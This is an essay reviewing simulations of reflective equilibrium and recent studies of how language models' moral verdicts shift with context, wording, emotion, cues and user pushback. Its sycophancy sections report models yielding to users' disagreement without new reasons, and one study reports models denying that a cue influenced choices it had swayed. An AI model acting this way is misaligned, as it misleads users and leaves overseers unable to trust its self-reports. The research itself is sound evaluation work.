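Some of these results might depend on arbitrary details. For example, the formulas square each shortfall, and nobody has given a reason for that. Freivogel and Cacean compared the squared version with a linear one that uses 1 − x in place of 1 − x². They also compared the full search, where the person considers every possible theory and set of commitments, with a local search, where she can change her view of only one sentence at a time. Local search is more like what people do. The simulations used 576,000 set-ups, with six to nine sentences and 36 combinations of weights.

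The first three columns below count each distinct fixed point once. The last gives the share of all global optima that the process found.

| Version | Fixed points that are optima | That are full equilibria | With consistent commitments | Optima found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, full search | 76% | 9% | 73% | 49% |
| Linear, full search | 73% | 23% | 73% | 33% |
| Squared, local search | 33% | 5% | 69% | 27% |
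| Linear, local search | 45% | 20% | 82% | 14% |

Full equilibria are much rarer here than in the original examples, mainly because the averages include weights that hardly ever produce them. The weights matter just as much for consistency. Freivogel and Cacean report that commitments that were consistent at the start stayed consistent at least 95% of the time, but the process removed an initial inconsistency in only 42% to 64% of cases. In the linear versions, these averages combine opposite results, because the process always removes the inconsistency when account has more weight than faithfulness and never does when faithfulness has more weight. Giving up a commitment that contradicts the theory raises account by a fixed amount and lowers faithfulness by the same amount, so the outcome always depends on which has the larger weight.

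Fifty-eight percent of the set-ups had more than one global optimum. In those set-ups, even a person who searched perfectly could not use the score to choose among the optima.

### Taking cases one at a time

In the original model, the person knows every sentence from the beginning, so the model can't show what happens when cases come to her in different orders. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which cases arrive one at a time.

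Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, and covers every case that differs from the central case by no more than the tolerance. When the person's intuition about a new case conflicts with her principle, she can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case or change the tolerance. She never reverses a decision to accept or reject a case.

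That last rule makes order matter. Suppose her principle has YYYY at its centre and allows one difference, and she intuitively accepts both NNYY and YYNN. If NNYY comes first, she can cover it by moving the centre to NYYY. But no centre is within one feature of both cases, so when YYNN arrives she has to either suppress her intuition about it or become much more tolerant. If YYNN comes first, she faces the same choice about NNYY instead.

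Besides the order of cases, the choice between possible revisions can cause divergence. Someone whose principle is centred on YYYN can cover NYYY by moving the centre to either NYYN or YYYY. Two people with the same principle, intuitions and order of cases could choose different centres and then classify later cases differently.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people and found that the members of a group tended to diverge. All ten reached the same equilibrium only when they shared a great deal, such as their intuitions, starting principle and ways of handling conflicts. The researchers conclude that when real communities agree, it is probably because people influence one another.

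They argue that their simplifications favour the method, so real people should find agreement even harder. They are right that the simplifications improve each person's chances of reaching some equilibrium, but it is less clear that they make agreement more likely. A rule against reconsidering old verdicts makes the effects of early accidents permanent. People who could go back to NNYY after seeing YYNN might undo some of the effects of order, though they would need a reason to keep one case over the other.

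### What the models leave out

Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their simulations. Ruth can't be surer of one verdict than another, and she can't discover a new argument. Her background theories appear only indirectly, through the arguments that link the sentences. The simulated people also never talk to each other.

The measure of systematicity is also flawed, because it gives any theory with a single principle a score of 1, however little the theory implies. A theory whose only principle is that the bystander may turn the trolley scores as high as the theory that one should always save the most lives.

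The pools are also tiny. Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's argument has 25 sentences, which would give a person roughly 850 billion sets of commitments to consider at each step. Freivogel and Cacean warn against extending their results to pools of that size. Because a computer generated the arguments at random, none of the sentences is true or false, so the simulations can measure only whether people move closer together, not whether they approach the right answer.

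### Whether any of several equilibria is justified

Critics have used the possibility of divergence to argue that reflective equilibrium doesn't justify moral views at all. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. People who follow the method correctly can reach equilibria that contradict each other.
2. The method gives no reason to prefer one of these equilibria to another.
3. If there is no reason to prefer a view to its rivals, nobody is justified in holding it.
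4. So reaching equilibrium doesn't justify anyone's moral views.

The simulations support the first premise for people who consider only a few sentences, but the premise may seem less threatening when they consider more. Ruth and Omar were choosing between two crude principles, and Ruth gave up her verdict on Switch only because the pool contained no better one. If the pool also contains e, the restricted principle from her earlier reflections (one should save the most lives, except by killing someone as a means), she can keep all three of her original verdicts and get a perfect score of 1.

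Omar's position changes too. Principles m and e each contradict one of his verdicts, so they tie and he has to choose between them at random. If he picks e, he will agree with Ruth about everything, but if he picks m, he will approve of pushing the man and of killing the patient. Wider reflection has made agreement possible but not certain, and in a larger pool it could also create new ties. Michael DePaul, who defends wide reflective equilibrium, expects it to leave a small number of significantly different moral views instead of one. That seems a reasonable guess, though nobody has run a large enough simulation to check it.

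The second premise leaves out the possibility that some starting judgments are better than others. If Omar's verdict on the surgeon counted double, e would beat m, and he would end up agreeing with Ruth. Beisbart and colleagues note that the model could easily include such weights. But the weights would have to come from outside the method, because confidence alone is a poor guide, as Kelly and McGrath's example of the advocate of random killing shows. So the premise is true of the method alone, but not once we add evidence about which intuitions to trust.

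The third premise is the most doubtful. *Permissivists* hold that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion reasonable. Two historians may study the same documents and disagree about why a war began, because one cares more about a simple explanation and the other about fitting every document. At most one of them is right, but it would be harsh to call both unjustified. The weights in the model allow for this kind of difference. Freivogel thinks his results support a pluralist view of justification, and that the small number of equilibria keeps this view from implying that every position is justified.

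Permissivism helps Ruth more than it helps Omar, because she can point to judgments that favour e over its rivals. Omar knows that his verdict on pushing the man depends on a random choice, which is no evidence that pushing is permissible. He may be allowed to adopt either principle for practical purposes, but he shouldn't be confident in whichever he picks. He can be more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley, since he would believe that whichever principle he picked.

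The argument therefore leaves open the possibility that some equilibria are justified. But it gives people a reason to find out which of their verdicts depend on where they started or the order they followed, and to hold those verdicts less firmly. Scanlon and the philosopher Folke Tersman both stress that a person who learns that others have reached a different equilibrium may have to reconsider her own.

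### Values defined by ideal reflection

Divergence is a bigger problem for theories that use reflection to define what is valuable than for those that use it only to discover what is valuable. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, describes one such view, *idealizing subjectivism*, on which a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value. The idealised version might know all the relevant facts and have had unlimited time to think.

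Carlsmith worries that the many ways of idealising someone could produce people with different values. One version of Omar might read philosophy for a thousand years, and another might spend that time working in a hospital. Two versions might also read the same books in a different order. Choosing which version has authority seems to require values, but the theory was supposed to tell Omar what his values should be.

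Two people can be justified in holding contradictory views even if only one of them is right. But this doesn't settle a disagreement between Omar's possible idealised selves, because on this theory only what his idealised self would think makes a view right for him. If one idealised Omar approves of pushing the man and another condemns it, there may be no fact about which of them he should listen to.

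A defender could count only the values that all of a person's idealised versions share. The theory would then imply that Omar should approve of turning the trolley, but it would imply nothing about pushing the man. This weaker position is sensible if the versions agree about most things, but if they shared very little, the theory would imply little about what anyone should value. In Freivogel's simulations, 77% of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium led to only one, so an individual's results needn't vary widely. But those simulations held the weights and arguments fixed, and different idealisations of a real person could vary both.

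Michael Smith's theory of reasons is more demanding, since it requires all fully rational people to converge in what they want. If Ruth and Omar's first result survived full information and flawless reasoning, then on his theory neither would have the reason they think they have.

Carlsmith's own conclusion is more modest: people can make mistakes by the standards of what they already value, and they can treat some hypothetical version of themselves as an authority, but they have to decide to do so themselves. This seems right as long as the idealised versions disagree. If nearly every reasonable way of idealising Omar led to the same verdict on Push, he would have little left to decide. Carlsmith allows that the answer depends partly on such empirical facts.

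### Coherence and accuracy in language models

Researchers have found several ways for language models to become more accurate without anyone telling them the right answers, sometimes by as much as training on correct answers would achieve. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods all work by making a model's answers more coherent, exactly or approximately. It is surprising that coherence can make a model more accurate if it can't settle which view a person should end up with.

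They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that pushing the man is wrong and, when asked separately, a 51% chance that it is permissible. Taking the more likely answer to each question produces a contradiction. But if the model has already answered "wrong", it may give "permissible" only a 20% chance.

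| Answers | Joint probability | Coherence (log base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and permissible | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | −3.06 |
| Wrong, and not permissible | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | −1.06 |

The second pair is more coherent, so the method would choose it. With thousands of questions, nobody can check every combination of answers, so Qiu and colleagues have the model pick one question at a time and answer it again in light of all its other current answers. Over many rounds, this tends to produce highly coherent sets of answers.

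Their definition requires the joint probability to be the same whichever question comes first. Bayesian conditioning meets this requirement, but a language model that reads its earlier answers in sequence does so only approximately, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Order effects could therefore return in practice.

Qiu and colleagues consider a model that has a few correct answers to learn from and many questions without answers. The model can fit the few correct answers in countless ways, most of which will fail on new questions. A standard remedy is to penalise sets of answers that are improbable under some prior. Their main theorem is that, among such penalties, the one with the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy uses the prior closest to the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that the best such prior available in practice is a model already trained on a vast amount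 of text. Penalising answers that are improbable under that prior amounts to rewarding coherence.

Coherence helps only because the scattered answers already contain information about the truth. Goodman held the same about people's beliefs, and Qiu and colleagues say that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. Making the answers fit together lets the better-supported ones correct the others. The theorem guarantees only a minimum, so greater coherence may not raise accuracy every time.

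Qiu and colleagues suggest that their results support reflective equilibrium by connecting it with accuracy and truthfulness. This is plausible for factual questions, since human writing about chemistry or geography is mostly right. But "accuracy" in the theorem means matching the answers that the data-generating process would give. If people supply the moral answers, a more accurate model better predicts what those people would say. A model trained on the writings of slave owners, and graded by slave owners, could become more coherent and score as more accurate while its verdicts on slavery got worse.

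## Testing language models with pairs of cases

A model can be coherent and still give bad verdicts, so researchers also test whether its verdicts depend on the right facts. They usually compare two versions of a case. For example, a researcher tells a language model that a driver hit a pedestrian and asks whether the driver is to blame. In a new session, the researcher repeats the story, adds that the brakes had failed, and asks again. If the verdict changes from "yes" to "no", the model has responded to a fact that matters. The verdict should not change if the researcher adds only that the driver was wearing a green jacket.

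Presenting the second case in a new session keeps the first answer from influencing the second, because a model can normally access only the current conversation. People may remember the first version, so experimenters have to use two groups or wait and hope that participants forget. But the model never revises a judgment in this test, so the test shows only which verdict it gives on each set of facts. A model that does well could still change its answer too easily, or not at all, when someone objects.

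A model's answers also depend partly on chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. If a model blames the driver in 55% of sessions, two answers to the same question will differ about half the time. Researchers therefore ask each question repeatedly, or read the probabilities directly if the developer makes them available.

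The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes after an edit. An edit that lowers the probability of "to blame" from 95% to 55% doesn't count as a flip, because "to blame" is still the more likely verdict, but a drop from 51% to 49% does. Some studies therefore also report the average shift in probability. Either figure means little unless it is compared with how much answers change when the same question is repeated. When people judged hard dilemmas twice, a week apart, their verdicts changed 14% of the time.

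### Contexts that bear on the verdict

Such a test requires facts that affect moral verdicts. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) was an early source of them. It built on Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of acts without further context. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine. Learning that the other person is a colleague strengthens that verdict, and learning that it is a toddler weakens it. ClarifyDelphi generates a question for the user, whose answer shows which kind of context applies.

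To train ClarifyDelphi, the researchers had another model invent a strengthening and a weakening answer to each question. Delphi then judged the act in light of each answer, and ClarifyDelphi received a higher reward the more the two verdicts differed. Asking "Who did you offer it to?" is rewarded more than asking "When did you offer it?" An obvious weakness of this training is that it treats a fact as relevant whenever it changes Delphi's verdict. If a trivial fact changed the verdict, ClarifyDelphi would learn to ask about it. In 2023 a dataset of defeasible rules of thumb supplied many more everyday acts, with contexts that make them more or less acceptable and explanations of why.

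*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* instead used contexts chosen by researchers. Its dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a rule such as "do not kill". In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers added up to three kinds of context to each dilemma and tested 22 models, from small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected 60 answers to every version by asking the question in three wordings, with the options in both orders, ten times each. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of any dilemma.

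The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often models or people chose to break the rule. The figures for models come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three kinds of context. Open models are those that anyone can download.

| Context | In the hostage case | Open models | Closed models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Killing the leader could also prevent further crimes | +11.1 | +9.1 | +8.3 |
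| Emotional | A recording carries the hostages' screams | +5.8 | +7.7 | +10.5 |
| Relational | The hostages are your family | +4.8 | +6.3 | +12.2 |

On average, the models responded most to consequences, while people responded most to family ties and friendship. The ranking for people is uncertain because the survey covered so few dilemmas. The true relational shift could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 points, and the consequentialist one from 4 to 13. The survey also told people to follow their gut, which may have increased the effect of the emotional and relational contexts. Most respondents (86%) had a European background.

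A model can agree with people about the original cases and still respond differently to context. GPT-4o-mini matched the survey's verdict on 13 of the 20 dilemmas, more than any other model. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched it on only 7, but emotional details tended to move it most in the same dilemmas where they moved people most (a correlation of 0.61).

These shifts aren't clearly good or bad. The researchers wanted to make certain features more prominent without changing what would happen. Edits that did this, such as adding the screams, gave the model almost no new information, since anyone can guess that hostages are terrified. A large shift in response to such an edit would be inconstancy. But preventing further crimes is an extra benefit and so a real reason to revise the verdict. People disagree about whether family ties should count. The study also had no irrelevant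 edits for comparison, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't show how much of each shift would have occurred with any added sentence.

### Edits that should make no difference

For irrelevant edits, the largest test is by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the posts in three ways:

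- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as that the weather was unusually warm.
- Changes in point of view turned "I dated my ex" into "The main person dated their partner", or kept the first person but replaced the forum's slang with "Am I at fault?"
- Persuasive edits added a line such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

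| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips after surface edits are largely noise, but their noise floor is too high for this comparison. It is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree, while the flip rate compares only one new answer with the model's usual one, which leaves fewer chances to disagree. If there are two possible verdicts, a single repeat will differ from the usual verdict only about one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs disagree, so the comparable floor for all four models is roughly 3% to 6%. Surface edits therefore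 probably do change a few verdicts. The evidence is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate is well above even their higher floor.

Changes in point of view have a much larger effect, which noise can't explain, but it is less clear that these changes are irrelevant. A person describing their own quarrel has an interest in the verdict, so a judge might reasonably trust that account less than a neutral one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also admit that such rewrites can subtly change how responsible or deliberate someone seems. Still, if a model's verdict on who is at fault in a break-up depends on whether the post begins with "I" or "the main person", users who tell the same story in different ways will get different advice.

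Across all the edits to the posts, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. Of those flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame, or about 7% of all verdicts. The rest did not. For example, a change from "the other person is at fault" to "no one is at fault" still clears the narrator. As we might expect, models seem to be least stable on close calls. Flips were most common when the original verdict was that everyone or no one was at fault, and when a model's repeated answers to the unedited post already varied.

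Edits meant to persuade sometimes had the opposite effect. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the posts, adding such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The added line is weak evidence about the narrator, though it gives no new fact about the quarrel, and people may also think worse of someone so sure of himself.

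The researchers then kept the posts the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. They compared three structured formats. One asked for the verdict and then an explanation, one reversed that order, and one moved the same instructions into the *system prompt*, the part of the input where developers normally put standing instructions. Any two formats gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

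Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than anything else they tested. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they ran the format tests on a sample of 1,200 posts with equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, over half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were the most stable. The format sample therefore has a larger share of fragile cases, which would raise its flip rates whatever the researchers changed. Still, the effect is too large to ignore, and the position of the instructions is no justification for blaming someone.

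In another condition, the researchers gave a model the post with no instructions. It blamed the narrator in 9% of cases instead of 38%, and usually offered sympathy and practical advice. Some of the change comes from the difficulty of turning free-form advice into a verdict, since two people who tried it agreed on only 66% of a sample. But a test that makes a model pick a culprit may not predict well what it tells users who just describe a quarrel.

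### Pushing a verdict both ways

The effect of a persuasive line can depend on which side it favours. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, ran each dilemma with no added line, with a line favouring option A, and with a matching line favouring option B. In one set of dilemmas, the model chooses which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old ones. The added lines included "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups, and a claim that people in a recent survey preferred saving it. The researchers also used a set of questions about stereotypes and a set of everyday conflicts between values. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B.

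| Dilemmas | Average shift from an added cue | Shift from simply asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Stereotypes | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Everyday conflicts | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

Trying to influence a model in both directions can reveal a bias that a single test would miss. Suppose a model saves the young half the time when nobody tries to influence it. Adding a line that favours the young raises this to 80%, but adding a matching line that favours the old lowers it only to 45%. The model is swayed more easily towards the young, although it looks impartial without either line. About 40% of the conditions that looked neutral in the first two sets of dilemmas had a statistically significant imbalance of this kind.

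Some cues backfired, pushing choices in the opposite direction. Backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the dilemmas about whom to save, 10.5% in the questions about stereotypes, and almost none in the everyday conflicts. When GPT-5.2 answered without first writing out its reasoning, 73% of its significant effects on the stereotype questions were backfires. In many of the runs with written reasoning, the model objected to the cue as discriminatory and then overcorrected. When Blandfort and colleagues asked afterward about a sample of the choices, in 78% of significant backfires the models correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference, so researchers can't rely on a model's own account of what influenced it.

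Reasoning before answering did not make models steadier overall. In the dilemmas about whom to save, it weakened the effect of the user's preferences and of emotional appeals. But when the prompt included three sample answers that all favoured one group, reasoning more than tripled the samples' effect. Models treated the samples as clues to what the task required, as a person might on an unfamiliar test.

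Models tended to link bad traits with poor people, but they were much easier to push away from that stereotype than further toward it. Blandfort and colleagues point out that such a model may be preferable to one that yields equally to pressure in both directions.

### Adding a feeling

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, changed only the narrator's stated emotion. For example, a narrator buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one began with "Feeling joy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. The effects were largest in Qwen-3-8B, a small model, whose ratings rose by 1.21 on average with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24.

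The researchers also used groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They added the same emotion to all four claims and checked whether the unreasonable ones now got higher ratings than the reasonable ones. This happened in up to 20% of groups, with the highest rate in Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was only 3% to 4%, which may be little more than noise.

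Four people rated 100 of the everyday acts for comparison. Their average ratings rose slightly, by 0.20 with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' pattern. But four people are too few to show how people in general respond, and these four disagreed about the negative emotions. The contrast is also mainly with the smaller models, since GPT-5.1's ratings shifted about as little as the people's did.

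Emotions are sometimes relevant too. Remorse is a negative emotion, but it made the models' ratings more favourable. Someone who feels remorse about an act has noticed a reason against it, which may improve our opinion of the person. But it shouldn't make the act itself more acceptable, and the researchers asked about acceptability. The models' ratings may mix judgments of the act with judgments of character, as people's sometimes do.

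### Looking for a ranking

All these tests compare a model's verdicts on versions of one case. Its verdicts on different cases should also be consistent with each other. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge cruelty worse than disrespect. This is called *transitivity*. A model that violates it can't be choosing by how wrong each act is, because no ranking of the acts from worst to least bad would match its choices.

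In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They wrote one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked each model which was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They presented every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

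In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), a single ranking fit all 21 choices. Random choices would fit a ranking only about once in 400 tries, because 21 two-way choices can come out in about 2.1 million ways and only 5,040 of those match a ranking of seven items. Only 8 sets (13%) met a stricter standard, in which the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 meeting the stricter standard.

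The stricter standard seems too demanding. If two wrongs are about equally bad, a good judge should be unsure which is worse, so 90% confidence would be a mistake.

The results for presentation order are more worrying. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which wrong came first in each pair changed the ranking or changed whether a ranking existed at all. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. We should not accept this fault in a model just because people's judgments also depend on order.

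Averaging hid most of this instability. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers across severity levels and orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in earlier research also ranked these two as worst and least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets of answers. Averaging over the two orders is a sensible way to cancel a preference for whichever option comes first, so the pooled ranking may reflect something real about how a model responds to content. But a user asks a question once, in one order, and so gets one of the unstable answers rather than the average.

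Intransitive choices count against a model more than transitive choices count in its favour. If the options in every pair appeared in the order of the same underlying list, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfectly transitive ranking.

### Contradictions within one ethical theory

Verdicts can also contradict each other outright. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in the models Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote four scenarios and asked about each in terms of duties, consequences and virtues, with three differently worded questions for each approach. They then translated the answers into logical formulas about what is obligatory or permissible and compared the three answers pair by pair.

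The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, comes from a scenario in which someone lies to a dying mother with dementia, saying that her late husband is at the grocery store. In that scenario, 7 of 9 pairs of answers about duties conflicted. Across all scenarios, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Even the lower figure probably overstates the problem. One question about the mother included the objection that lying violates a duty to tell the truth, and another included the objection that telling the truth puts a rule above protecting her. Both ended with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" meant lying in the first and telling the truth in the second. In the researchers' worked example, Llama treats the lie as compassionate and defensible in both answers. The researchers count the answers as conflicting because the verdict depends on motives and consequences in one, and on weighing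 honesty against harm in the other. Those are different emphases, and a person could hold both views at once.

The three models are also far smaller than the leading ones. The newest models tested in any of the studies here were GPT-5.2, the Claude 4.5 models and Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since. We can't assume the problems have gone away. The larger models were steadier when Saim and Jiang added emotions, but GPT-5.2 still responded strongly, and often backwards, to a one-sentence cue.

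### Scoring two models

Suppose researchers test two models on 100 relevant edits and 100 irrelevant ones, with these results.

| | Flips after relevant edits | Flips after irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 24% |
| Model B | 20% | 4% |

Model A looks better on the relevant edits and model B looks better on the irrelevant ones, but neither measure is enough alone. A model that reversed its verdict after every edit would get 100% on the relevant edits, and a model that condemned everything would get 0% on the irrelevant ones, the best possible score.

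To combine the two figures, we have to decide how bad each kind of error is. If every relevant edit should change the verdict, A makes 64 errors in total, with 40 missed changes and 24 unwarranted ones. B makes 84, with 80 missed changes and 4 unwarranted ones. A is better if the two kinds of error are equally bad, but B is better if an unwarranted change is more than twice as bad as a missed one.

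How often each kind of change occurs in real use also matters. People probably reword their questions much more often than they add a decisive fact. If there are ten irrelevant changes for every relevant one, A gets about 25% of them wrong and B about 11%.

These calculations are valid only if a relevant fact should always change the verdict, and often it shouldn't. Learning that the driver was slightly over the speed limit should raise his blame a little, but someone who already blamed him has no reason to reverse that verdict. If only 20 of the 100 relevant edits justified a flip, at least 40 of A's flips would be mistakes. B's 20 flips could all be correct, or B could have flipped on the wrong cases. Researchers therefore need an expected verdict for each case as well as an overall rate. They should also include facts that strengthen the original verdict, which should make a model more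 confident in it without changing it.

The noise floor, the share of verdicts that change when researchers repeat the same question, helps explain the errors. If A's noise floor is 20%, the irrelevant edits add only about 4 points. Most of A's errors then come from random variation, and taking the majority of several answers to each question could fix many of them. If the noise floor is 3%, the irrelevant details cause most of the errors, and a majority vote would leave most of them.

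### Performance, competence and who decides what is relevant

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues called for tests of *moral competence* as well as *moral performance*. Wasson and colleagues describe performance as giving morally appropriate answers, and competence as giving them in response to the considerations that make them appropriate. A model might excuse the driver only because "the brakes failed" often appears near "it wasn't his fault" in its training text. It would perform well on the original case. If the researcher changed the story so that the brakes failed an hour *after* the collision, a competent judge would blame the driver again, but this model would still excuse him.

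Pairs of cases are well suited to finding such failures because they change the relevant fact and keep nearly everything else the same. A single pair cannot show that a model is competent, since the model might have learned that pair too. Confidence in a model should grow as it correctly judges many new variations, including some in which the usual verdict is wrong.

Testing with pairs of cases requires someone to decide in advance which facts are relevant. ClarifyDelphi left this decision to another model. Contextual MoralChoice took its contexts from moral psychology, which identifies what influences people's judgments, but not everything that does so is relevant. The order in which people read two stories, for example, also influences them. A survey of what people think *should* matter would be better evidence, though a largely European sample might give family ties less weight than people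 elsewhere would.

Companies could also let whoever deploys a model choose how sensitive it is to context. Contextual MoralChoice reports that adjusting Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity while it ran could raise or lower its sensitivity to each kind of context. The paper suggests that a legal system might need low sensitivity and a personal assistant more. This method lets developers set the sensitivity, but it doesn't determine which setting is right. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many different users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. If so, there may be no single correct setting for disputed considerations such as kinship.

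Researchers can make progress without settling those disputes. They can ask people with different moral views to classify each edit before any model sees it, and base the main score on the edits that nearly everyone classifies the same way. For example, nearly everyone would agree that warm weather doesn't affect who was at fault in a quarrel, and that a brake failure does affect how much the driver is to blame. For disputed edits, researchers can test whether a model applies its own standard consistently. If it judges a driver less harshly when his sister is asking, it should do the same when his brother is asking, and should continue to do so when the story changes from "I" to "the main person".

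## Testing how language models revise a judgment during a conversation

To test whether a model will revise a verdict, researchers have to continue the conversation after the model gives it. Suppose a model blames a driver who hit a pedestrian, and the user replies, "I don't think he's to blame." If the model then excuses the driver, it may be showing *sycophancy*, the tendency to shift toward a user's view more than the reasons given justify. If the user had instead said that the brakes failed, the same change would have been justified.

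### Counting every change as sycophancy

In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), Rabby, Papon and colleagues tested thirteen models that can interpret images. Each model judged whether an image showed something morally wrong. The user then disputed the verdict without offering new evidence, and the model answered again. The researchers counted every switch from one verdict to the other as sycophantic. On a set of 1,264 images, the rate ranged from 2.5% for GPT-4o to 66% for InternVL3.5-38B.

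Some of those switches would probably have happened even if the user had only repeated the question, and others were corrections. Rabby and colleagues also measured how often each model gave up a right answer and how often it gave up a wrong one, according to the dataset's labels. On a second set of images, several models became more accurate after the user disagreed.

A model may also switch toward the user's view without deferring to the user. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, at first condemned about half of the images and accepted most of the rest. After the user disagreed, it condemned 99.9% of all the images. This looked like deference when the model had first accepted an image, but it also kept condemning images that the user defended. Its sycophancy rate was 48%, even though it gave nearly the same answer for every image after the user disagreed.

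The opposite mistake is to reward a model for never changing its verdict. A model that always repeats its first answer has a sycophancy rate of zero, however bad that answer was. Rabby and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step about what the image shows could cut the rate from 27% to 0.7%. This may be a real improvement, but an instruction never to change an answer would have lowered the rate at least as much. To tell whether a model is judging better or just repeating its first answer, researchers also have to give it good reasons to change.

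### How far away the other view is

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied what makes models give way on 78 moral dilemmas. In one, a hospital short of beds must decide whether to first treat a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. Eight models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent), and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's developer doesn't provide these probabilities, so the researchers asked that model each question 20 times instead.

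In the first experiment, the researchers reminded the model of its answer and added a one- or two-sentence argument for a position on the other side of the scale. For example, a model that had answered 5 might read that the young adult has more years left to live. When the new position was one or two points away, most models' average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way toward it. When it was four or more points away, most moved only 7% to 24% of the way. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved further toward distant positions, and Qwen-2.5 moved by about the same fraction at every distance.

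Wang and Koch compare this to the human tendency to accept views close to one's own and reject those beyond a certain limit. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that a short argument moves a model by about one point however distant the position it argues for. GPT-5.4-mini closed 43% of the gap to nearby positions and 24% of the gap to distant ones. If those gaps were typically two and five points, it moved 0.9 points toward nearby positions and 1.2 toward distant ones. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 0.9 and 0.6 points. A judge who shifts slightly after a two-sentence argument is still listening, and the small shift may be proportionate to the argument.

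Distance is also hard to separate from the strength of the model's first answer. A model that starts at 7 can't be given a nearby opposing view, because every position on the other side is at least four points away. The researchers adjusted for this statistically. They also had another model rate the arguments, to check that the distant positions hadn't received weaker ones, and the effect of distance remained in nearly every model that had shown it.

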